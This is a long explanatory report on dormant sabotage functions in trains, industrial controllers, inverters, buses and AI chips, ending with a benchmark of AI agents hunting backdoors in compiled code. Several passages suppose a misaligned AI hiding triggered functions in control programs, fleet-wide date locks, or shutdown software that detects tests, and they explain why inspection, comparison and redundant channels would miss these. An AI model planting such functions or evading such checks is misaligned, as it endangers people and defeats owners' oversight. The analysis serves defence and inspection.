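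That doesn't prove who did. The technical evidence comes mainly from people SPS hired, and SPS had money at stake. But CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, considered their conclusions trustworthy. A manager at another operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that his company had 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only with these trains. According to rysiek, the screens in the driver's cab, which a separate system controls, apparently displayed a copyright warning if a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, the same limit as in one of the locks. Newag cites the warning as proof that the hackers knew they were infringing its rights. When asked what made the warning appear, its spokesman said the company did not know because it was not the author.

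### Regulators, parliament and the courts

SPS complained to UOKiK, the Polish competition authority, in July 2022. By November the authority had a report that included the GPS locations. Newag says UOKiK declined to open a case that year because it saw the matter as a civil dispute arising from the operator's lack of access to the software. According to Gizmodo, the Dragon Sector team also went to the authorities in 2022 and decided to go public after about a year without much progress. They presented their findings at a conference in Warsaw on 5 December 2023.

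Publicity brought more official attention. The team, Newag and several operators took part in three hearings held by a parliamentary group between January and March 2024. Prosecutors in Kraków took over an investigation into suspected fraud and interference with computer data. Rolling Stock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* reports that the competition authority had also taken up the case, and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim seeking an apology and compensation for the time the trains stood idle.

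Newag had meanwhile sued SPS and the hackers in Warsaw for almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million). The first hearing was on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused the company's request to hold the trial behind closed doors. Much of the dispute concerns a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-13/20, which allows a lawful purchaser of a program to decompile it (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors, even if the correction consists of disabling a function. Newag contends that neither SPS nor the operator lawfully held the software. According to rysiek, the company also argues that the team changed only a setting, not the program, and so corrected no error and had no need to decompile it. The obvious reply is that they had to understand the program to know which setting to change. The suit was ongoing in July 2025, apparently without a ruling on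 who wrote the locking code.

### If no lock had been activated

Three people without source code got a train running in about two months. One of them has since helped build a benchmark that tests AI agents on similar work. But the way the trains failed helped the team a lot. Because a train would not start, SPS had a reason to pay for the search, and the team could check each guess quickly. The trains also failed one at a time, so the team could compare them with trains that still worked.

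If an AI had instead written the same hidden function into every train, and it had not yet been activated on any of them, the settings that the team noticed would all have been zero. Comparing the trains' programs would not have helped either, because a comparison can only reveal a function that some trains have and others lack. Of the 29 trains that the team examined, five seemed to have no hidden functions, so a random pair had about a 30% chance of including one train with such functions and one without. That chance would have been zero if all 29 had the same function. A date lock shared by the whole fleet could stop every train on the same morning, leaving no working train for comparison.

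An owner could still compare each software update with the version before it. This might have drawn attention to the removal of the unlocking sequence, but it would not expose a function present from the first delivery.

An inspector could also test for the conditions themselves by connecting a controller to simulated sensors and feeding it false dates, distances and positions, including a two-week stay at a rival's workshop. This would probably have set off several of the locks in the Impuls trains, but only an inspector who suspected a commercial motive would have thought of trying the workshop. The conditions a misaligned AI would choose are much harder to guess, and reading the code might not reveal them either. The coordinates in the trains' code stood out because they matched real places, but a secret number used as a trigger could look like any other constant.

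The law could also be an obstacle, because the European ruling protects purchasers who decompile a program to correct errors, and the owner of a train that runs perfectly has no error to cite. An owner who wants to look for dormant functions would be safer negotiating access to the code, and the right to analyse it, before buying the train.

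## Stuxnet and Triton: false readings and a compromised shutdown system

Stuxnet and Triton, two pieces of malicious software, gave intruders ways to keep an industrial process running when it should stop. In a refinery or chemical plant, that failure is more dangerous than an unwanted stop like those the locks caused in the Polish trains. Outsiders added the code to existing plants, so neither is a case of a designer hiding a function. But once the code was in the controllers, plant staff were about as likely to notice it as if the original programmer had written it.

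### The layers of a plant

A plant's PLCs read the sensors and drive the valves and motors, and operators follow the process on screens in a control room. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a detailed analysis of Stuxnet, explains that the display software takes its numbers from the PLCs' memory. If those numbers are false, every screen and software alarm that uses them is wrong.

A safety instrumented system is a separate controller that monitors a plant's readings. According to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, it raises an alarm or brings the plant to a safe stop when readings leave their permitted range, and it should run independently of the other equipment. It does nothing visible while the plant is running normally, so operators can go months without seeing whether it works.

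Many machines also have a hard-wired stop. Pressing its button opens an electrical circuit, which cuts power to the motor or lets a spring close a valve that electricity was holding open. This involves no software, so an intruder has nothing to reprogram. Some stop buttons, however, only send a signal to a safety controller, whose software then stops the machine.

### Recorded readings at Natanz

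Stuxnet almost certainly targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant used thousands of gas centrifuges, connected by pipes into groups of 164 called cascades. The centrifuges, whose rotors spun at up to 63,000 revolutions per minute, were an old design and broke often. Iran therefore built a protection system that closed valves around a failing centrifuge and released excess gas to keep the rest of the cascade running.

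The earliest known version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. One infected controller could affect six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The controller's original program ran normally most of the time. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the malware first waited for the plant to settle into steady operation, which could take about 30 days. It then recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the gas pressure rise. The operators' screens and the automatic alarms received the recording. The original program kept running, but it was responding to the same false readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves.

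Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear out the rotors early, not destroy them all at once. Hundreds of centrifuges failing together would have prompted an investigation that could have found the cause.

From 2009, a newer version changed the speed of the rotors instead. It commanded the motors to speed up by about a third for 15 minutes, and roughly a month later to slow almost to a halt and speed up again, over 50 minutes. The motors may not have had time to reach those speeds. Langner found that only the valve attack showed operators recorded readings, although popular accounts often say the speed attacks did too. The speed attack suspended the original program, so the controller's memory kept the last speeds from before the attack. Rotor speed is normally constant, so an unchanging number would have looked right. Langner adds that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the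 difference if they had taken off their ear protection.

Stuxnet also infected the manufacturer's software that engineers used, on ordinary Windows computers, to read the controller's program. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the infected software hid the malicious blocks and returned clean copies of the altered ones, so an engineer who suspected the controller and checked its program this way would not have seen the changes. An uninfected computer would have shown them. A company that uses an AI both to write its control programs and to display or summarise them for reviewers would have a similar weakness.

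### How Stuxnet came to light

Someone submitted a copy of an early version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and McDonald and colleagues think that version may have been in operation since November 2005. No antivirus company understood what the file was. It looked like an ordinary project for Siemens controllers, and Langner says the only odd thing about it was the missing copyright notice and licence terms.

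VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported the newer version in June 2010, about two years and seven months after someone had submitted the early one. The newer version was much easier to notice because it copied itself between Windows computers, using several previously unknown security flaws and stolen digital certificates. By late September it had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran. Symantec did not report until August 2010 that Stuxnet could also alter industrial controllers and hide the changes. Its analysts found inactive code for the valve attack in the newer version and judged it unfinished. They learned only later, from the 2007 file, that a working version had existed.

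Stuxnet was exposed by the way it spread, apparently not by the plant's own instruments or staff. An AI that writes a controller's program does not need to spread its code, because engineers install it themselves, so a hidden function in that program would lack the feature that exposed Stuxnet.

The damage was not clear evidence of sabotage either, because centrifuges at Natanz often broke anyway. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects the plant, said that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. With 8,692 installed at the peak, that is about 870 a year, or 220 in three months. A thousand is well above that, but a batch of badly made parts could also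 explain it, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose in the following months. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor equipment Stuxnet looked for. Iran's president did acknowledge that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

### Intruders in a refinery's safety system

Langner warned in 2013 that designers had built safety systems to be reliable, with spare processors and checks for corrupted code, but not to withstand an attack. Four years later, intruders reached the Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The malware became known as Triton.

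According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders had entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall, then worked their way to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Dragos, an industrial security company cited in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, said the plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against recommended practice.

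In early June the intruders accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted operations. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and then in their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual and blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after about a week. The specialists were looking for a defect rather than an intruder, but they had the affected controller and knew the product better than anyone.

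The intruders had two more months before the safety system shut down part of the complex, at 7:43 in the evening on 4 August. E&E News reports that the engineers on duty saw nothing abnormal on their screens or in the plant. Investigators later found that the controllers had stopped after failing one of their own checks, which compares the program code on each controller's redundant processors. Accounts differ on how much of the system tripped. Idaho National Laboratory counts six controllers, while E&E News describes two emergency shutdown systems and says that at least six controllers were compromised.

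A team from Saudi Aramco, a part-owner of the plant, found the malicious files soon after the shutdown. The plant was idle for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue. Specialists did not fully understand what the malware could do until November.

The check that exposed Triton compares copies of a program. It detects damage to one copy, or a clumsy alteration that leaves the copies different. It would not detect a function that the safety system's programmer had included from the start, because every copy would contain it, just as comparing trains would not expose a lock present in the whole fleet.

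Triton caused no physical damage, and the shutdown was probably a mistake. E&E News's sources believe the intruders wanted to keep their access until they had a use for it. Disabling a safety system does not make a process dangerous if it is running normally, but people could be hurt if someone interfered with both at the same time, according to a US government report quoted by SecurityWeek. The worst outcome at Petro Rabigh would have been an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. The US government has attributed Triton to a Russian state research institute, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*.

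### A key left in the wrong position

Each Triconex controller has a key-operated switch on its front. The controller should refuse changes to its program when the switch is set to "run", and it accepts them when the switch is set to "program". The intruders could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in the "program" position. Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime, attributes this to laziness, since turning the key meant a ten-minute walk from the control room. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security later advised plants to remove the key and to show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in "program" mode.

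If the staff had turned the keys back, they would probably have stopped the intruders from installing Triton, but they might not have stopped a copy that was already installed. An official report quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018) found that the malware let its user change the controller's memory and run code with the key in any position, including "run". The key switch apparently works by sending the controller's firmware a signal that determines whether it accepts changes, and the malware could alter the firmware in memory. A switch that physically disconnected the memory's write circuit would not have had this weakness.

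### What makes an off-switch trustworthy

These two cases suggest that an owner should look for an off-switch that is independent of the machine it is meant to stop, including when an AI has designed or controls that machine. The switch needs its own sensors as well as its own controller, because a shutdown system that receives a recording of normal pressure will do nothing, even if its program has not been tampered with. It also needs to have no network connection through which the controlled system, or someone who has taken it over, could change the shutdown program. At Natanz, the protection system could still isolate centrifuges as they broke during the speed attack, which left it alone, but the valve attack compromised the protection system itself and removed that defence.

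At least one route from the button to the machine should also contain no software. A relay that cuts the power to a motor has no memory or clock, so nobody can program it to work at some times and fail at others. Someone could still sabotage it, for instance by bridging its contacts with a wire, but the relay would then fail every test, and an electrician could find the wire.

Removing power makes a machine safe only if the machine is harmless without it. Some chemical reactions need continuous cooling, and an aircraft can't be switched off in flight. Stopping such a system safely takes a sequence of actions, which software usually manages. Engineers can sometimes reduce the problem by changing the process, for example by placing cooling water above the reactor so that gravity delivers it.

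Then the owner has to test the switch while the machine is running under its normal load. A contact that opens easily when no current flows may weld shut at full current, and a valve that closes in an empty pipe may stick against full pressure. Such tests are expensive. Petro Rabigh's shutdown cost about $94,000 a day in lost revenue, and although a planned test would be much shorter, a manager will be tempted to postpone it or to test only the signal and not the valve.

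Tests work much better on simple hardware than on software. If a relay has cut the full current every month for five years, it will probably do so in an emergency, because the relay can't distinguish an emergency from a test. Software can detect a test, as Volkswagen's engine controllers did, so a shutdown program could pass every scheduled test and still fail in an emergency. Unannounced tests at varied times would be harder to detect but could not rule out such a failure.

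The owner also needs sole control of the switch. A stop that someone else can operate remotely is itself a danger, which is why suspected remote shutdown functions in exported inverters, buses and chips cause concern.

### Two shutdown channels and one designer

Plants often install two shutdown channels in case one fails. Suppose that each has a one in a hundred chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

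0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

Now suppose that the same designer built both channels, and that the one in a hundred is the chance that this designer has secretly disabled both. The chance that both fail is then still one in a hundred, so the second channel adds no protection, and neither would a third from the same designer. Pressing the button again might help after a random fault, but it wouldn't help here.

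Real systems fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers often assume that a share β of each channel's failures has a common cause that affects both, and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, the chance of losing both is roughly

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is for shared failures and the second is for two separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01, the formula gives these results:

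| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

If only one failure in ten has a common cause, the pair is about eleven times as likely to fail as multiplying the channels' failure probabilities suggests. So making the channels different helps the plant more than making each one slightly better.

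Testing can't easily show which row of the table applies. To be 95% confident that a single channel fails less than once in a hundred times, an engineer would need 299 tests in a row without a failure, which would take almost 25 years at one test a month. Showing directly that a pair fails less than once in ten thousand times would take about 30,000 tests. Nobody runs that many, so the figure of one in ten thousand rests on the belief that the channels are independent, which depends on who designed them, from which parts and with which tools.

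The belief is hard to defend if copies of one AI model write the programs for both channels, just as it is for chips from two suppliers that rely on the same design agent. An owner could have people or an unrelated model write one of the programs, but two models trained on similar data may still share some faults. Using a plain relay for one channel would be safer where the process allows it.

Sabotage also invalidates a second assumption, that dangerous conditions and safety system failures occur independently. If pressure in a plant becomes dangerous once in ten years and the safety system fails one time in a hundred, an accident should happen about once in a thousand years. An attacker who controls both the process and the safety system can make the two coincide on any day they choose, so that estimate no longer applies.

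### AI in control systems

Industrial plants already use AI, though mostly not to write safety programs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries described its uses in December 2025 in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers that control physical equipment. Near the machinery, plants typically use small predictive models, for instance to detect early signs of a fault. Some newer PLCs run such models themselves, and one use is to help keep equipment in a known safe state. Large language models are more common in business offices, where they work on data exported from the plant.

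Language models can also affect the machinery by helping to write its programs. Siemens, whose controllers Stuxnet attacked, sells an assistant that drafts PLC code from a plain-language description. CISA expects more devices to have built-in AI for engineering and for changing how equipment is controlled, and its advice already allows for AI that updates control logic while a plant is running.

CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control environments, because they are not reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. It also wants plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. Where possible, plants should send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. Owners should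 test AI systems away from live equipment first, and log their inputs and outputs.

CISA wants suppliers to disclose which of their products contain AI, where the models run, and any sign that the AI could take an inappropriate action. It also wants customers to be able to switch the AI features off, but all of this is voluntary.

Most of the advice is sensible, and several parts of it would have helped at Natanz or Petro Rabigh. But it mainly covers AI that runs in a plant, and the risks from errors, outside attackers and models that become less accurate over time. A PLC program written by an AI poses a different problem, because the finished program may be ordinary ladder logic with no AI in it. An inventory of AI components would then not include the program, and switching off the plant's AI features would not affect it.

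CISA's advice to keep a known good state for restoring a plant's systems has the same problem. A backup protects against later changes, such as Triton's, but it would contain any hidden function the AI had put into the original program.

Keeping a person involved also provides less protection than it might seem. Operators at Natanz watched screens throughout the attacks, but they could judge only what the screens showed. CISA partly addresses this problem by advising that staff be trained to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings, and their own senses. For a centrifuge, the check could be as simple as a microphone in the hall, connected to a recorder that the control system can't reach.

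## Inverters, buses and Nvidia chips suspected of remote shutdown functions

CISA's advice against permanent connections concerns AI systems, but many machines come with a permanent connection that the manufacturer uses to diagnose faults and install firmware. In 2025, disputes arose over whether foreign manufacturers could use such access to switch off Chinese solar inverters, Chinese electric buses in Norway, and an Nvidia chip sold in China. No published evidence shows that any manufacturer did so, and only the bus operator described a test.

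### Undocumented radios in solar equipment

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses, and its settings determine when it disconnects. Manufacturers build in remote access for updates and maintenance, and utilities usually install a firewall to stop the inverter from communicating directly with China.

On 14 May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. According to the full text in TechCentral, these experts take apart grid equipment to look for security problems. Similar devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. A cellular radio doesn't use the utility's network, so a firewall on that network can't block it.

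Two people described the devices to Reuters, which did not name them because they lacked permission to speak to the press. They would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, so the share of affected devices is unknown. The report gives no part numbers or test results. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo". The trade magazine pv magazine India (2025) said it could not verify the claims.

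China's embassy in Washington accused the critics of "distorting and smearing" the country's achievements in infrastructure. Huawei, the world's largest supplier of inverters, declined to comment. The sources had not named any manufacturer. The US Department of Energy did not confirm the discovery. It said that manufacturers often fail to disclose fully what their products can do, and that buyers need to know about undisclosed functions even though they may not be malicious.

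Reuters described a modest official response. The department was working on contract terms and inventories of the software in each product. A software inventory would not list a radio, though it might list the driver that runs it. Two senators had already proposed a bill to stop the Department of Homeland Security from buying batteries from six Chinese companies from October 2027, but it was still in committee and did not cover inverters. Some utilities were acting without a ban. Florida Power & Light, the state's largest, was trying to buy its inverters elsewhere, according to two of Reuters' sources.

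The possible damage is easier to estimate than the likelihood of an attack. An industry association estimated that over 200 of the 338 gigawatts of solar capacity Europe had at the end of 2024 depend on Chinese inverters. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption, while an expert quoted by DW put the figure at roughly 10 gigawatts. Even the higher figure is no more than about 5% of the capacity that depends on Chinese inverters. If a home inverter handles 5 kilowatts, an attacker would need to control the inverters in 600,000 homes to reach 3 gigawatts.

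An attacker might not need hidden radios to reach those homes. Most households have no utility-grade firewall, so the manufacturer's ordinary update service could probably reach their inverters. A hidden radio would matter more at a large solar farm whose operator had blocked that service. DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

### A bus inside a Norwegian mountain

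In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two buses in a mine at Sandvika, outside Oslo, where rock blocked outside radio signals. The buses were a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. Testers drove the buses there, according to MCAC's *Chinese-made buses in Norway can be halted remotely, spurring increased security*, and took them apart, according to MojaNorwegia's *China Could Shut Down Buses in Oslo. Test Reveals Major Security Risks*.

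The Yutong bus could receive updates over the air, but the VDL bus could not, so it was of little interest. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong had access to the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter does not report that its testers stopped a bus this way, and ScandAsia describes the access as legitimate and for maintenance.

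Yutong said the data is encrypted, stored in Germany and used only to maintain and improve its vehicles, as quoted by Fortune (2025). This addresses concerns about spying better than concerns about sabotage, since where Yutong stores its data doesn't affect the commands it can send.

Ruter also wanted to know whether the cameras could be used for surveillance. At first it said they were not connected to the internet. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*, updated in June 2026, says they do send images over the internet, but only to the bus operators, through a system fitted later. This is still reassuring about Yutong, but it shows that even an owner who has had a bus taken apart can be wrong about one of its connections, and that a test of a new bus may not cover equipment added afterwards.

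Ruter then put a barrier between the bus and the manufacturer. The bus has only one route to the outside world, so Ruter can monitor and delay signals, giving its staff time to examine an update before it arrives. Ruter is also developing firewalls, demanding more security in new contracts, and planning tests of more vehicles in 2026. The experts who did the test compare today's buses to a car from 2016 and warn that the next generation will be harder for an owner to isolate because its systems will be more closely connected.

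### Telling a covert channel from a maintenance link

Unlike a covert channel, a maintenance link is known to the customer, who can monitor or close it. The mobile connection in the Yutong bus is a maintenance link, even if it reaches further into the bus than Ruter would like. If the anonymous sources described the radios in the solar equipment correctly, they would be covert channels, because the engineers who designed the utility's network could not monitor a route they didn't know existed. If the radios were on the parts list and could be switched off, they would be maintenance links.

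Testers therefore have to compare what a device contains and does with what its manufacturer has declared. Radio shielding helps because any signal they pick up inside the mine or metal-lined room comes from the device itself. They can also see which functions stop when the connection is lost. But a radio that only receives may give off no detectable signal, and software could behave differently when there is no network, much as Volkswagen's did on the dynamometer. A small test network inside the shielded space would partly solve this by giving the device something to connect to.

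Testers can also record the device's traffic. Encryption may hide the content of a message, but the recording still shows its size, its time and usually its destination. If an inverter contacts an undeclared address, that needs an explanation. A month of routine status reports doesn't rule out a remote shutdown function, because the manufacturer might not send a stop command until the second month. A recording made at the utility's firewall would also miss any traffic over a hidden radio.

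Taking the device apart can reveal such a radio, but someone still has to find out whether it works. A manufacturer that uses one circuit board in several models might leave an unused radio on some of them and forget to list it. That explanation is plausible for a radio with no antenna or power supply, but much less so for one with an active SIM card, which someone must be paying for, and a data line to the controller that switches the inverter off. The Reuters report doesn't include these details, which would be more informative than the discovery of the devices alone.

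### One function for repair, espionage and sabotage

Even a full description of the connection would not show why the manufacturer built it. If a bus manufacturer finds that its batteries overheat while charging, it has to change the code that decides when a battery disconnects to fix the problem remotely. The same access would also let it make every battery disconnect on a chosen date. Its engineers need data from the buses to find the fault, and an intelligence service might use the same data to learn where the buses go. The hostile update may not exist until the day someone sends it, like the program that an attacker would load through the Leon3's hidden login.

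A remote update function is weak evidence of intent to sabotage. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of manufacturers plan sabotage, and that all of them build in remote updates, as do 95% of honest manufacturers. Finding the function would then raise the chance that a manufacturer plans sabotage from 5% to only about 5.2%. An unlisted radio would be stronger evidence. If half of the saboteurs and 5% of the honest manufacturers had one in their products, finding it would raise the chance to about 34%. That figure depends heavily on how often honest manufacturers leave parts out of their documents, and the Department of Energy's remark about poor disclosure suggests that this is not rare.

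The danger would remain even if the manufacturer were honest. Ruter reports that experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong. The provider has since dealt with them, but an intruder who takes over an update service may be able to send whatever the manufacturer can. If an AI model writes the updates, its code also reaches every connected machine. The company's good faith is not evidence of the model's purpose, which would be at least as hard to infer from a suspicious find as the company's. An owner can avoid some of these questions by controlling what reaches the machine, whoever sent it.

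### China's accusation against Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over its H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. It demanded an explanation and documents about "backdoor safety risks", according to Fortune (2025). According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator justified the summons by saying that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature.

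None of this shows that the H20 contains the technology, which could be ready for use without being in that chip. The statement doesn't describe any test. The regulator may have had secret evidence, but its request for documents suggests that it was still looking for evidence.

China's concern had some basis in American politics. Reuters had reported earlier in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, was planning a bill that would have regulators require tracking of exported chips and would prevent chips from starting up without a valid export licence. The second measure is a form of remote control over whether owners can use their chips.

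Nvidia denied the accusation at once, and again in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hostile actors could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It distinguished this from optional software that the owner controls, such as a program for finding a lost phone. By that standard, the remote access that worried Ruter in the Yutong bus is fairly close to the dealer's remote control, although it works through updates rather than a dedicated switch.

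Outsiders can't easily check Nvidia's denial, because microscope inspection is slow and requires a trusted layout to compare the chip against, which the Chinese regulator presumably doesn't have. But a remote shutdown command has to reach the chip through its server, so an owner can block it by running the server with no outside connection. This wouldn't stop a timer already inside the chip from shutting it down.

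The chip's functions can also change after the sale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that Nvidia's chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia could add location reporting with a firmware update. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted there doesn't expect this to take much work. So even if Nvidia is right that its chips contain no tracking hardware, China could reasonably worry about a later update. But a server's owner has more control over whether to install an update than the owner of a bus that receives updates over the air.

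### Location checks on exported chips

The American plans have since moved towards checking where chips are, and away from switching them off. One method is to time a reply. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns an answer signed with its own secret key, and the server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

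Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply is less informative, since a nearby chip on a congested network can also be slow. The method also assumes that only the chip can produce its signature.

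Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the location accuracy at about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would not be noticed. Well-resourced opponents might be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

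In December 2025 Nvidia presented monitoring software for data centres, which it said was optional, installed by the customer and unable to change how a chip works. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, apparently the same tool, for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far and lets customers prove their chips' identity and location for US government audits. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

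Fleet Intelligence is neither a kill switch nor hidden functionality, because reporting a chip's location doesn't let anyone turn it off, and customers know about the reporting. But Nvidia's defence in 2025 also relied on the user's consent, which means less when a company has to accept the software to keep buying chips. Only Nvidia's two newest chip generations support the signed reports, according to Voltgrid News, and the H20 belongs to an older one.

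Congress may require location checks or something similar. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Department of Commerce a year to require a way to verify whether an exported chip has been diverted. The department could choose timed replies or periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that an owner who can predict an audit can prepare for it.

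The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law opposes the plan, arguing that location checks would create new vulnerabilities and that some kinds are easy to fool. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips.

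The bill has probably overcome its main obstacle in Congress. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's approval was the last one needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, the final text had not been released and the measure was not yet law. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that an earlier draft did not require a kill switch and postponed stricter controls, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. Foster's proposal to stop unlicensed chips from starting up therefore seems to have been dropped from this bill, at least for now.

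### What the accusers could prove, and the cost of isolation

| | Solar inverters | Yutong buses | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the concern | Two anonymous people, through Reuters | The operator, Ruter | China's internet regulator |
| Published finding | Unlisted communication devices, number unknown | Manufacturer's access to battery and power controls | None about the chip itself |
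| Evidence of remote shutdown | Possible, according to the sources | Possible in theory, according to the test | None |
| Known sabotage | None | None | None |
| How an owner could isolate it | Remove or disable the radio | Filter the single connection | Run the server offline |

Ruter had the strongest evidence and, it seems, the easiest remedy, since one barrier covers the bus's only outside connection. Removing that connection would be more disruptive. Particle.news' *Norway Disables SIM Modules in Chinese E‑Buses After Remote Access Test* reports that Ruter took out the SIM cards and lost GPS, passenger information and communications as a result. This may be wrong, because Ruter's own accounts mention only monitoring and delaying the signals. Delaying the signals also holds back updates that fix security flaws.

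Nobody has published a cost for removing hidden radios from inverters. A technician would probably have to visit each one, since a firewall can't block the radio and the owner can't rely on the manufacturer's software to switch it off. At an hour per visit, a thousand technicians working full time would need about four months to cover the 600,000 homes in the earlier example. A utility with a few large solar farms would have far fewer inverters to open, and could check a sample first.

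A company that runs an H20 server offline loses remote support and has more trouble renting the chips to outside customers. A company that trains its own models might accept that, but a cloud provider could hardly operate that way. The provider could still restrict and record the server's outgoing traffic, which would help it notice if a chip sent its location to an unexpected address.

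## AI agents as inspectors of firmware and chip code

Restricting a machine's connections limits the harm a hidden function can do, but the owner still doesn't know whether the machine has one. To find out, someone has to read the code, which took hundreds of hours for the Polish trains. Michał Kowalczyk, one of the engineers who read it, later built the benchmark BinaryAudit with the company Quesma to test whether AI agents could do this kind of work. In it, agents look for backdoors in programs without access to the source code.

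### Backdoors in network programs

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added hidden functions by hand to open-source programs that help run computer networks, such as the web server lighttpd and the remote-login server Dropbear. They then compiled the programs into machine code, which removed most of the names and structure that make source code readable. The agents received only the compiled versions and free analysis tools such as Ghidra, which the train engineers had also used. In most tasks, an agent had to decide whether a program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function. Grabowski and colleagues did little to disguise most of the backdoors and think a skilled human could find them fairly easily.

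In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which covers 33 tasks and 26 models, the best agents were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each found 49% of the backdoors. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reported backdoors in 17% of the clean programs. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% and raised no false alarms, but it found only 9% at its default setting. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5.4 found only 18% even at its highest setting.

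The figure of no false alarms is less certain than it looks. Scores on individual tasks are multiples of one third, which suggests that each agent had three attempts at each task. Even if all 33 tasks had used clean programs, 99 attempts without a false alarm would show only that the true rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a rate under 0.001%. Confirming that would take about 300,000 attempts on clean programs without a false alarm.

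### What the agents missed

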